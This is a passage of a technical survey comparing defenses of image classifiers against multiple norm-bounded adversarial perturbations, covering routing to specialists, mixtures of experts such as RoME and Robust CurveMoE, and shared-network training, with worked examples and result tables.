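If an l-infinity specialist is 42.1% accurate and an attacker can misroute 10% of images, accuracy is at least 32.1%. If the attacker can misroute half of them, this lower bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The defense then depends on the last two premises, which imply that the wrong specialist will still classify many misrouted images correctly.

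The fourth premise is the most doubtful for neural networks. It assumes that when the type classifier outputs l1, the perturbation is nearly always like those the l1 specialist trained on. But the type classifier is also a neural network, and a small change to an l-infinity perturbation might flip its output to l1 while leaving the perturbation as spread out as before. The l1 specialist would then receive a perturbation that its training did not prepare it for. Testing whether this happens requires attacking the type classifier and the specialists together.

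### A worked case of the trade-off

The two-label task from Tramèr and Boneh can show how routing limits an attacker when the types are easy to tell apart. The budgets and other numbers here are illustrative and are not those of the PROTECTOR proof. Suppose the strong feature always equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 weak features has variance 1 and a mean of 0.08 times the label. Let z be the sum of the weak features divided by 100, which gives it variance 1 and a mean of 8 times the label.

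The l-infinity specialist uses only the sign of the strong feature, and the l1 specialist uses only the sign of z. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by 0.12, and an l1 attacker has a total budget of 2. For an input with the label +1:

- Without an attack, the strong feature is +1 and z is about 8.
- The l-infinity attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature but can lower z by 0.12 × 10,000 / 100 = 12, to about −4.
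- The l1 attacker can flip the strong feature to −1, but can hardly move z, which stays at about 8.

Each specialist fails almost completely against the other type of attack. A router can distinguish the two attacks by multiplying z by the sign of the strong feature. The product is about 8 for a clean input, −4 after the l-infinity attack and −8 after the l1 attack. The router uses the l1 specialist when the product is below −6 and the l-infinity specialist otherwise. It misroutes an input only when z is more than two standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, which happens for 2.3% of inputs. The same inputs fail under both attacks, so union accuracy is 97.7%.

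Each attacker's budget covers only one of the two changes it would need to do better. The l-infinity attacker would have to push a typical product below −6, a drop of 14, but its budget allows only 12. The l1 attacker would have to move z by 2 after flipping the strong feature, which would take a further budget of about 200.

A slightly larger l-infinity budget breaks this defense. At 0.14 per feature, the attacker misroutes half the inputs. At 0.16, the product is about −8 after either an l-infinity or an l1 attack, and accuracy under l-infinity attacks falls to 2.3%. The two kinds of attacked input then have the same distribution, so Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility result applies and no other router can do better than chance on average.

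The example does not require separate networks, however. Adding z to 6 times the sign of the strong feature and taking the sign of the result gives the same answers as the router and its two specialists. A single classifier can learn this rule if it is flexible enough and its training finds it. Complete separation is useful when training specialists and a router finds such a rule but training one network on all the types does not.

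### Weighting whole networks with a gate

*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* also keeps a complete network for each perturbation type. It uses soft routing, in which a gate weights the experts for each input, whereas PROTECTOR chooses a single network. Some experts are adversarially trained against a particular perturbation type, and others are ordinary networks trained for accuracy on clean images.

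Soft weights avoid hard routing's abrupt switches between networks, but they let a wrong expert affect the answer even when the gate ranks the right one first. Suppose two experts give probabilities for "cat" and "dog", and the image shows a cat. The right specialist gives "cat" 60%, while the attack has fooled the other expert into giving it 1%. The mixture answers "cat" only if

$$0.60\,w+0.01\,(1-w)>0.5$$

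where w is the weight on the right specialist. This requires w to be above 0.83. Hard routing would need only w above 0.5. If instead the right specialist gives "cat" 99% and the fooled expert 40%, a weight of 0.17 is enough, and soft routing succeeds in many cases where hard routing would fail. The better choice depends on how confident the experts are when they are wrong. That is a particular concern for MoRE's clean-image experts, because an undefended network can be very confident in a wrong label under attack.

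The gate can also cause gradient masking. To address this, MoRE adversarially trains the gate together with the last fully connected layer of every expert. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 of the network's 11 million parameters, so nearly all of each expert stays unchanged, but the final layers can adjust to being part of a mixture. PROTECTOR's equation does not require its specialists to make this adjustment.

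With this arrangement, adding a perturbation type takes fairly little training, because the defender trains only a new expert and then retrains the gate and the final layers. Each added expert increases the compute needed to run the mixture, whereas PROTECTOR always runs the type classifier and one specialist, however many it has.

### Perturbations beyond the three norms

Whole-network specialists are most attractive when the perturbation types have little in common. MSD compares steps in several norms inside one attack, so it cannot directly include fog or snow. MoRE can give each of these conditions its own expert and train the gate to select it. Its experiments cover adverse weather as well as adversarial and clean images.

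Maini, Chen and colleagues extended PROTECTOR to spatial attacks, which move parts of the image, and recoloring attacks, which change its colors. They report large gains in robustness against a set of attacks that includes these and attacks limited by several norms. Spatial and recoloring changes may be easier to distinguish from norm-limited noise than l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks are from each other. But if each type has its own specialist, the number of ways to send an attack to the wrong one grows quickly, from six with three types to 20 with five. One specialist that fails badly outside its own type can weaken the whole system against all the other types.

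*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, 2023), a broader benchmark, tested 16 defended models against nine attack types, including norm-limited, spatial and color changes, at 20 strengths each. The models had made progress on average robustness, but all of them did worse than random guessing under the worst-case attack. The range of strengths makes this test harder than union accuracy at three fixed radii, so PROTECTOR's gains on its own set of attacks do not show how it would perform on this benchmark.

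## A shared network with small type-specific parts

Four normalization branches add fewer than 60,000 parameters to a ResNet-18, while using three complete specialist networks triples its 11 million parameters. Most designs from 2025 and 2026 fall between these sizes, attaching small expert parts to a backbone shared by all perturbation types. The expert parts must have enough capacity for each type, and the router must learn to use different parts for different types, which it does not do automatically.

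### Generating a specialist from a small network

An earlier attempt to shrink the specialists did without a shared backbone. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training*, used hypernetworks, which are small networks whose outputs serve as the weights of a larger one. They trained one hypernetwork for each of the three norms. For each layer of the larger network, the hypernetwork takes a short learned vector, called an embedding, and turns it into that layer's convolutional weights:

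$$\theta_p^{\,l}=H_p(z_p^{\,l})$$

Here p is the perturbation type, l is the layer, z is the embedding, and H is the hypernetwork. Adversarial training updates the hypernetwork and the embeddings but does not change the convolutional weights directly.

Each hypernetwork consists of two linear layers and produces weights in blocks of 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864. A layer with 128 input and 128 output channels needs four such blocks, each with its own embedding. Each specialist needs fewer parameters because it uses the same hypernetwork for all its layers. The specialists share nothing, so training against one perturbation type cannot interfere with training against another.

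On CIFAR-10, the three hypernetworks and their embeddings had 4.9 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million for one ordinary ResNet-50 and 70.6 million for three. The generated specialists were nearly as robust as complete, conventionally trained networks. Under l2 attacks, the l2 specialist had 62.7% accuracy, against 64.0% for the complete network, and under l-infinity attacks, the l-infinity specialist had 42.5%, against 42.8%. A specialist therefore needs far fewer independent parameters than a full network has. This saves only storage, because the defense still runs all three full-sized networks on every image.

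The defense runs all three because it has no router. It keeps the output with the lowest entropy, $-\sum_c q_c\log q_c$, where $q_c$ is the probability that a network gives to class c. Entropy is low when a network puts most of its probability on one class. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.33, while 0.6 and 0.4 have about 0.67, so the defense would keep the first output. Averaging the three outputs did better against each norm separately but much worse under a worst-case attack.

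This rule fails when a network is confident and wrong. Gong and colleagues added a fourth hypernetwork, trained only on clean images, and accuracy on clean images rose from 82.3% to 90.2%. But accuracy under each of the three attacks fell to almost zero, probably because the undefended network gave the most confident answer on attacked images.

The main measure, trade-off accuracy, somewhat favors the hypernetwork defense. It amounts to the mean of six figures, one of which is accuracy on clean images, so even an undefended network scores 15.6%. The hypernetwork defense scored 58.0%, the best shared network 56.8% and three complete specialists 59.7%. Under the worst-case attack alone, the hypernetwork defense had 40.8% accuracy and MSD had 42.2%.

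The hypernetwork defense's overall lead comes mostly from l1 attacks, where it scored 68.1% and MSD scored 53.5%. The 68.1% may be too high. In the same experiments, the complete network trained on l1 attacks had 78.1% accuracy under l1 attacks but only 1.5% under l2 attacks. Gradient masking caused a similar failure in Maini and colleagues' l1-trained network, so a better l1 attack might remove much of the lead.

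### Low-rank experts

A low-rank expert is a small correction to a layer that stays in place for every input. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a 512 × 512 matrix W, which has 262,144 parameters. The correction is the product of a 512 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 512 matrix A. The product has the same shape as W, but B and A together have only 8,192 parameters, about 3% as many. The inner dimension, here 8, is the rank. With K experts and router weights $\pi_k(h)$, the layer computes

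$$h'=Wh+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(h)\,B_kA_k\,h$$

Each $A_k$ reduces the 512 input values to eight numbers, and $B_k$ turns these into a change to the output. Four such experts would add 32,768 parameters, while four full copies of $W$ would need more than a million.

*RoME*, which Woo Jae Kim and colleagues released in July 2026, uses experts of this kind. Every image passes through the shared weights regardless of routing, so those weights can hold the features needed for all types, and the experts can specialize in the features that differ between types.

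A low rank limits the number of directions in which an expert can change the output, but not the size of the change. Using the wrong expert can therefore still do great harm, as using the wrong normalization branch did in Lo and Patel's video classifier.

### Routers that ignore the type

Kim and colleagues chose low-rank experts because they had found two faults in ordinary mixtures of experts trained against several norms. The experts tended to learn the same features, common to all perturbation types, and to miss the features specific to one type. The routers learned nearly the same routing pattern for every type.

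When each expert is a full layer, it uses much of its capacity for work that the other experts also do. Whatever attack it specializes in, it has to process edges, textures and shapes before the network can classify anything. A low-rank expert doesn't need to repeat this work because W already does it.

The fault in the router removes the reason for having a mixture. Suppose three experts are matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$, and the router gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for every input. The output is then

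$$(0.5\,W_1+0.3\,W_2+0.2\,W_3)\,h$$

which is what a single layer with one fixed matrix would compute. Real routers vary their weights from image to image, for instance with the object in the picture. But if l1-attacked and l-infinity-attacked images receive the same pattern of weights, the two types still compete for the same parameters.

An ordinary classification loss does not prevent this because it measures only whether the predicted labels are correct, not how the router behaves. Gated batch normalization avoids the problem by training its gates to predict the perturbation type. *RoME* instead adds a loss term that makes the router use the experts differently for different types.

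A simple term of this sort, given here only as an illustration, would take the average router weights $\bar\pi_p$ for each type p and penalize their similarity:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\sum_{p<q}\frac{\bar\pi_p\cdot\bar\pi_q}{\|\bar\pi_p\|\,\|\bar\pi_q\|}$$

If two types have identical average weights, the pair contributes 1 to the term. If one has weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the pair contributes about 0.26. With such a term, the assignment of experts to types is still learned during training, and two types can share an expert to some degree. Gated batch normalization instead fixes one branch per type before training begins.

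The router also needs features that reveal the perturbation type. RoME's router uses local features from small regions and global features from the whole image. An l1 attack that changes a dozen of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 raises the image's average by only 0.004, but it stands out in the regions it changes. An l-infinity attack makes small changes across the whole image, so any one region gives weak evidence and the whole image gives much more. Using both kinds of feature gives the router a better chance of recognizing either attack.

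Kim and colleagues report higher union accuracy and higher accuracy on clean images than earlier multi-norm training methods, and better robustness to perturbations absent from training. The fault they diagnose could also arise in any mixture whose router learns only from the classification loss.

### A new router for each new attack

A defender may not know every attack in advance, but a shared network trained on one attack after another gradually loses its robustness to the earlier ones. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) addresses this with a fixed pool of experts and a growing set of routers. The backbone is CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. Its weights stay frozen, and the experts are low-rank additions to it.

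The network adds a router, a single fully connected layer, for each new attack. The router scores the experts, keeps the few with the highest scores and mixes their outputs. All the routers share the same experts, so what the network learned against one attack remains available for another.

The attack type is unknown at test time, so a separate component, the sentinel, chooses the router. The sentinel uses CLIP, which can compare images with text. For each attack, the sentinel has a sequence of 16 learned vectors followed by a word for the attack, and CLIP's text encoder turns this sequence into a feature vector. The sentinel compares the image's features with each attack's feature vector and picks the router for the closest match. This choice of router is hard, and the network then uses a soft mixture of the selected experts.

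The sentinel has to learn to tell new attacks from old ones, but Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid storing old training images. They keep only the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the image features for each past attack. When a new attack arrives, they generate substitute features for the old ones as

$$f=\mu+Lz,\qquad LL^{\top}=\Sigma$$

where z is a random vector from a standard normal distribution. The substitutes have the same mean and covariance as the original features, though they lose any finer structure.

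After each stage, Wang and colleagues save the parameters of the most active experts. At the next attack, they average the saved parameters equally with the current ones and continue training. Because the experts keep changing, an older router combines experts that differ from those it learned to combine.

Their experiments on ImageNet offer some support for RoME's diagnosis. In one version, all attacks shared the experts and the routing, with no sentinel to choose between routers. In another, each attack had its own router and the sentinel chose among them. A third added the substitute features (accuracy in percent):

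| Version | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 49.3 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| Experts with shared routing | 54.5 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| A router per attack, with sentinel | 66.5 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| The same, with substitute features | 70.3 | 67.4 | 68.5 |

Separate routers added about nine points under both attacks, more than the experts had added with shared routing. But the five attacks in this experiment differed mainly in algorithm, not in perturbation type. At least three of them, including PGD and AutoAttack, search for perturbations within the same l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. The result shows that separate routers help a network that learns attacks in sequence, but it is little evidence of whether they help to separate norms.

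A further experiment trained the network against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks in turn. Its final accuracy against them was 58.3%, 42.8% and 38.2% respectively, compared with 56.8%, 41.2% and 36.9% for the best competing method. For all seven methods, the reported union accuracy equals the l1 accuracy to two decimals. This could only be right if every image that each network classified correctly under the l1 attack was also classified correctly under the other two. The reported figure is more likely the lowest of the three accuracies, which is only an upper limit on union accuracy. The attacks were also short, with five steps for l-infinity and l2 and 15 for l1, so longer attacks could lower all the figures.

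The defense trains 58,000 parameters, while its competitors train at least 82 million. The frozen CLIP model still has to run for every image, so this difference mainly reduces the resources needed for training. The competitors may not have started from CLIP's weights, in which case some of the defense's advantage may come from its better starting point.

### Finding experts on a curve between two networks

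Robust CurveMoE, which Zhang and Wang presented in August 2026, copies whole layers from a family of related networks instead of adding low-rank corrections. This lets its experts start out different without each needing a full training run.

The construction begins with two networks of the same architecture. Zhang and Wang train one against l1 attacks and the other against l-infinity attacks, the pair of norms that conflicts most. They then treat each network's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and connect the two points with a quadratic Bézier curve:

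$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the l1-trained network, $\theta_2$ is the l-infinity-trained network, and ω is a third set of parameters that bends the curve. Every value of t gives a complete network, from the l1-trained one at t = 0 to the l-infinity-trained one at t = 1. At t = 0.5, each parameter is the sum of a quarter of its value in $\theta_1$, half of its value in ω and a quarter of its value in $\theta_2$. If these values are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6, the parameter is 0.7.

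The curve builds on mode connectivity, the finding that a path of networks with low loss often connects two separately trained networks. A straight path may pass through networks that perform badly, so the method learns a curved one. For each batch of images, Zhang and Wang choose t at random, build the network at that position and attack it with MSD, which covers all three norms. They then adjust ω to lower the loss, keeping the endpoints fixed. Networks near each end keep more of that end's robustness, while those in between offer other combinations of robustness.

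To save time, they update only 30% of the parameters in ω. A theorem limits how much this can cost. Let J be the training loss averaged over the curve, ω* the solution that full training would reach, and $\omega_S$ the best solution with some parameters frozen at their starting values. Then

$$J(\omega_S)-J(\omega^*)\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\,\|\Delta_{\text{frozen}}\|^2$$

where $\Delta_{\text{frozen}}$ is the change that full training would have made to the frozen parameters, and L limits how quickly the gradient of J can change. The proof starts at ω* and moves the frozen parameters back to their starting values. Because the gradient at ω* is zero, this raises the loss by at most the right-hand side. The resulting point is one of those that restricted training can reach, so the best restricted solution is at least as good.

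According to the bound, a defender should freeze the parameters that would have moved least. Freezing one that would have moved by 3 contributes nine times as much to the bound as freezing one that would have moved by 1. These distances are known only after full training, so Zhang and Wang substitute the squared gradient at the start. The substitute worked well in their test, though the theorem does not guarantee that it picks the right parameters. Updating the 30% of parameters with the largest squared gradients cut the time to train the curve by 36% and lowered each accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Updating a random 30% saved about as much time but lowered accuracy by more than four points on clean images and under l2 and l-infinity attacks.

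### From the curve to a mixture of experts

The most specialized networks lie near the ends of the curve, but Zhang and Wang avoid those that are weak against another norm. An attacker with an l-infinity budget might make the router choose an l1 expert that cannot resist l-infinity perturbations. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes the same danger in mixtures that face a single norm, where ordinary adversarial training can leave some experts weak.

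They therefore sample positions along the curve and give each one a score equal to its lowest accuracy over the three types:

$$A_{\text{rob}}(t)=\min\{A_{1}(t),\,A_{2}(t),\,A_{\infty}(t)\}$$

Only positions within two percentage points of the best score remain as candidates. The following invented accuracies show how the rule works:

| Position | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
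| Near the l1 end | 31 | 34 | 13 | 13 |
| Middle | 25 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Near the l-infinity end | 20 | 35 | 19 | 19 |

The best score is 19, so the rule excludes the network near the l1 end, although that network resists l1 attacks best. Dropping the weak l1-trained network from Liu and colleagues' three specialists similarly limited the damage from bad routing. The rule gives up some robustness under correct routing to limit the damage from wrong routing. When Zhang and Wang relaxed the rule, accuracy under ordinary attacks generally rose, but an attack aimed at both the router and the l1 expert did more damage.

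From the remaining candidates, they select the network with the highest accuracy on clean images and the one with the highest accuracy under each type of attack. The experts come from these four networks. One position can have the highest accuracy in more than one category, as the middle position does for l1 and l2 in the example. The corresponding experts then start out identical.

The final model omits most of the four networks' parameters. Zhang and Wang measure how strongly the loss under each attack responds to changes in each layer. They keep four versions of each of the three layers with the strongest average response, one from each selected network. All other layers come from a single base network, the candidate whose parameters are closest on average to those of the four.

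Robust CurveMoE's ImageNet-100 experiments use ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with roughly 5.5 million parameters. Each layer available for copying has about 296,000 parameters. Adding three extra versions of each of three layers therefore adds about 2.7 million parameters, while adding three complete networks would add about 16.5 million. The type-specific layers are still much larger than low-rank experts or normalization branches.

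Each of the three layers has its own router, which runs only the expert with the highest score. An image can therefore pass through the l1 expert in one layer and the l-infinity expert in the next, with 64 possible routes in all. Almost none of these routes corresponds to a network on the curve, and the routers start without training, so the assembled model needs fine-tuning. Zhang and Wang freeze the shared layers and train the experts and routers on

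$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{robust}},\qquad \alpha=0.6$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the classification loss on clean images and $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the loss on images attacked with MSD. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, each endpoint takes 150 passes through the data. The curve takes another 50 and the fine-tuning 50 more, for a total of 400.

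### How strong the evidence for Robust CurveMoE is

Zhang and Wang describe their method as, to their knowledge, the first multi-norm defense designed specifically for mixtures of experts. This is incorrect as stated, because *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* combined experts through a gate to resist several norms in April 2021, more than five years earlier.

Narrowing the claim to experts inside a shared network would exclude MoRE, which mixes complete networks, but not two other earlier designs. Wang and colleagues published one in September 2025 and tested it on three norms, and *RoME* appeared on July 7, 2026, seven weeks before Robust CurveMoE. Zhang and Wang do not cite MoRE or either of these designs. Robust CurveMoE is new in taking its experts from a curve and in requiring each expert to have some robustness to every norm.

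The missing references also weaken the experimental comparison, which includes no other mixture of experts. Zhang and Wang compare Robust CurveMoE with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier curve-based defense that produces a single network. On CIFAR-100 they used a wide ResNet and the usual CIFAR radii. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they used ViT-Tiny and radii of 75 for l1, 2 for l2 and 4/255 for l-infinity. They measured robustness with AutoAttack (accuracy in percent):

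| Dataset and defense | Clean | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.65 | 17.42 | 35.90 | 18.32 | 15.86 |
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.72 | 24.85 | 33.16 | 17.63 | 15.21 |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.34 | 28.40 | 36.48 | 19.71 | 18.23 |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.22 | 42.18 | 50.68 | 40.46 | 37.52 |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.90 | 62.10 | 49.80 | 38.20 | 35.84 |
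| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.58 | 67.62 | 54.34 | 41.96 | 39.65 |

Robust CurveMoE has the highest accuracy in every column. Its union accuracy is 2.37 points above the better baseline on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points above it on ImageNet-100. Its gains under l1 attacks are larger, at 3.55 and 5.52 points over MSD, but they do little for union accuracy, which cannot exceed accuracy under l-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy is 18.23%, already close to the 19.71% under l-infinity attacks alone. Raising it much further would require a better defense against l-infinity attacks, which an l1 expert cannot provide.

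The two baselines also have fewer parameters than Robust CurveMoE, so some of the gain may come from greater capacity. A useful control would be a mixture of the same size whose routing ignores the perturbation type. If it did worse than Robust CurveMoE, that would be evidence that type-specific routing helps beyond the effect of the extra parameters.

RoME's diagnosis makes this control especially relevant. Zhang and Wang's routers learn only from the classification loss, without type labels or a term that makes the types use different experts. The experts come from different positions on the curve, so the routers have some differences to use, but the two-point rule excludes the most specialized positions, and fine-tuning trains all the experts with the same loss. The reported accuracies do not show how often an l1-attacked image reaches the l1 expert.

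Zhang and Wang tried load balancing, a common training term that pushes a router to use all its experts about equally. It changed union accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on ImageNet-100, so they left it out. Load balancing would not correct a router that ignores the perturbation type, because a router that sends a quarter of the images of every type to each of four experts is already balanced.

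## The case for a single set of shared parameters

Robust CurveMoE beats the best shared network in its comparison by about two points of union accuracy, but it needs extra layers, routers and several stages of training. Researchers who favor a single set of shared parameters would rather put that effort into training one ordinary network better.

### One attacker and one set of perturbations

The argument for sharing parameters starts from the attacker's ability to use any perturbation in the union $S=S_1\cup S_2\cup S_\infty$. Maini and colleagues apply the usual min-max objective to this whole set. That objective does not involve perturbation types, and some perturbations belong to more than one type. For example, changing one pixel value by 0.03 is within all three of the usual limits for CIFAR-10.

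Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, shows how to train on this objective. If δ* is the perturbation in S that raises the loss most, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

A defender can therefore reduce the worst-case loss directly by finding the worst perturbation and taking an ordinary training step on it, without type labels, branches or a router. In practice, PGD and MSD only approximate δ*, so the theorem does not strictly apply, and the result depends on how good the search is. Maini and colleagues argue that MAX and AVG do poorly because they search each norm separately. Replacing MAX with MSD raised their union accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 points without adding specialists.

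A shared network also runs once per image and has no routing decision for an attacker to change.

However, the argument establishes only what to train against, and a mixture of experts can be trained on the same objective, as Zhang and Wang's is. Experiments are needed to determine whether one set of parameters can reach the same accuracy.

### Specialists as teachers

Specialists can be useful during training even if the defender discards them afterwards. In *Mutual Adversarial Training*, Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021) trained four ResNet-18 networks together on CIFAR-10, with one specialist for each of the three norms and a generalist that learns from them. Only the generalist classifies images at test time.

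In the version based on MAX, the training procedure attacks the generalist with each type and keeps the attacked image $x_k$ with the highest loss, where k is its type. The generalist's loss is

$$L_0=(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(p_0(x_k),y\big)+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_k(x)\,\|\,p_0(x_k)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_k$ are the class probabilities from the generalist and from the specialist for type k, and ℓ is a classification loss. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when the probabilities p and q agree. The specialist takes the clean image x as input, because an attacked image might make its predictions wrong.

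The divergence carries information that the correct label lacks. For a picture of a cat, suppose the specialist assigns 80% to "cat", 15% to "dog" and 5% to "truck". If the generalist assigns the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. If it swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "truck", the divergence is 0.11, although the classification loss is the same.

The table compares generalists with networks that Maini and colleagues had trained without specialists (accuracy in percent):

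| Training | Clean, alone | Clean, with specialists | Union, alone | Union, with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 81.0 | 84.5 | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 86.0 | 40.6 | 45.9 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 84.2 | 47.0 | 47.7 |

Teaching adds 13.1 points to MAX but only 0.7 to MSD, so it mostly makes up for weaker training. The best generalist beats plain MSD by one point. Teaching also requires more computation, since ordinary MAX runs three attacks per image, while the mutual version runs six, three on the generalist and one on each specialist.

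The benefit may not come from specialization. Liu, Lau and colleagues used a different classification loss than Maini and colleagues did, which could account for part of it. They also trained two networks against l-infinity attacks and had them teach each other. The networks reached 57.2% and 56.3% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 49.5% for ordinary adversarial training and 53.5% for MART, the method from which they took their classification loss. Teaching therefore helped even though both networks trained against the same type of attack. The gain was smaller under the Carlini and Wagner attack, where the better network reached 51.5% and MART reached 50.0%.

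### One network from the path between two specialists

Another way to use specialists without a router is to connect two with a curve, as Robust CurveMoE does, and deploy a single network from that curve. In *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Li and Liu (2023) connected l-infinity and l2 specialists for CIFAR-10. They first trained the curve on clean images, but the networks along it resisted neither type of perturbation well. When they trained the curve on MSD perturbations of both types, some networks along it resisted both.

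The deployed network was the one with the highest accuracy on its weaker of the two perturbation types. That accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 45.9% for MSD trained on the same two types. With l1 attacks added, which neither network had trained on, union accuracy was 36.3% for the deployed network and 34.4% for MSD.

For three attack types, they repeated the process. They connected an l1 specialist to each of the other two, took a network from each curve, trained these two further and connected them. The final network had a union accuracy of 41.5%, against 38.4% for MSD. It took 400 passes through the data, twice as many as MSD, though 250 of them used only one type of attack and so needed less compute. Another version, which reduced the compute further, made the l1 and l2 specialists by retraining the l-infinity specialist for just five passes, and reached 42.0%.

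### What separate parameters cost

Gated batch normalization shows how much a small structural change can add to the running costs. Liu and colleagues trained each defense for 40 passes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20:

| Defense | Training (hours) | Time for 10,000 images (seconds) | Union accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 12.4 | 0.58 | 24.9 |
| AVG | 20.4 | 0.60 | 28.2 |
| MSD | 7.7 | 0.61 | 37.9 |
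| Mode normalization | 214.8 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Gated normalization, two branches | 30.4 | 1.9 | 20.7 |
| GBN, four branches | 31.1 | 2.0 | 48.7 |

GBN takes four times as long to train as MSD and more than three times as long to classify images. In the 31.1 hours GBN took to train, MSD could have made about 160 passes over the training data instead of 40.

Liu and colleagues describe the extra parameters as additional means and variances, but the gates add many more. All but the first gate have a hidden layer of 512 units. Even if each of these 18 gates takes only one average per channel as input, together they add about 390,000 parameters, more than the roughly 270,000 in the ResNet-20. Gates that take whole feature maps as input would add tens of millions. The gate parameters can affect the label only through the branch weights, but they still take up memory and time.

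### Is it the separation or the extra capacity?

A design that separates parameters usually has more of them and often trains for longer. If it beats a shared network, the reason could be the separation, the extra capacity or the extra training.

Some of the comparisons with GBN are evidence against the last two explanations. The two-branch network also has gates and needs nearly the same resources, but its union accuracy is 28 points lower than GBN's. Mode normalization, which learns to divide images between two sets of statistics without type labels, takes almost seven times as long to train as GBN and performs even worse than the two-branch network.

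A larger shared network did not close the gap either. With a WideResNet-28-10 (about 36 million parameters), MSD's union accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 40.0%, so the small size of ResNet-20 does not explain why MSD scored so much lower here than in its original paper. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacks. The original evaluation did not include AutoAttack, which reduced the wide network's accuracy to 40.2%, compared with 47.5% under a 1,000-step l-infinity PGD attack. GBN's advantage over this larger network is good evidence for separation, if the attacks worked as well on GBN as on MSD.

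The evidence for Robust CurveMoE is less clear. Zhang and Wang varied the number of layers with separate experts (accuracy in percent):

| Expert layers | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, union | ImageNet-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.34 | 18.23 | 39.65 |
| 5 | 62.10 | 19.45 | 42.93 |
| 7 | 62.85 | 19.18 | 42.35 |

They attribute the gain from three layers to five to greater expert capacity. On ImageNet-100 that gain is 3.28 points, more than the three-layer model's 2.13-point lead over the best baseline. On CIFAR-100 it is 1.22 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Seven layers brought no further gain in union accuracy, while training time on CIFAR-100 rose from 14.6 hours with three layers to 35.5 with seven. Extra parameters therefore do not help indefinitely. However, these results do not separate the effect of capacity from that of routing by type, because each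 added layer brings both more parameters and another routing decision.

Extra networks can also help without any router. Wang, Li and Hero (2024), in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks*, introduced ERMC, one of Zhang and Wang's baselines, and tested it with one network from the curve and with the averaged outputs of several. On CIFAR-10, with an l2 radius of 1, they found (accuracy in percent):

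| Defense | Networks run per image | Union under PGD | Lowest of the three types under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 1 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| Croce and Hein's fine-tuning | 1 | 41.1 | 41.4 |
| ERMC | 1 | 41.9 | 44.0 |
| ERMC, averaged | 3 | 45.3 | 42.9 |
| ERMC, averaged | 5 | 51.4 | 49.3 |

Averaging five networks raised union accuracy by 9.5 points over a single network but took five times the computation per image. The result with three networks warrants some caution, because their gain under PGD became a small loss under AutoAttack. Five networks still gained more than five points under AutoAttack.

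Zhang and Wang, like Tramèr and Boneh, object to averaging because fooled networks can outweigh the correct one. That danger is smaller for Wang, Li and Hero, who chose only networks that exceeded accuracy thresholds under both l1 and l-infinity attacks. Robust CurveMoE's experts meet a similar requirement, so averaging them is a natural alternative to routing, but Zhang and Wang's comparison does not include it.

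### The reply from those who separate

Zhang and Wang's main reply is that sparse routing adds parameters without a matching increase in computation. Their ImageNet-100 model stores about 8.2 million parameters, but each image uses only about 5.5 million of them plus the small routers. A shared network of that size would use all its parameters on each image. This defense does not apply to GBN, which runs all its branches and gates on each image.

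Research on a single norm supports the efficiency argument. *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports a mixture that was 1 to 4 points more robust than the ordinary network it came from, with less than half the inference overhead. But that mixture had no perturbation types to separate, so its gain in robustness must have had another cause. Mixtures that face several norms may also gain robustness for reasons unrelated to perturbation type.

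The two sides are partly asking different questions. A mixture of experts adds capacity with little extra computation per image, which is a real advantage for a defender with limited computing time, whatever the experts learn. A test of whether perturbation types need separate parameters, however, should compare the mixture with a shared network of the same capacity.

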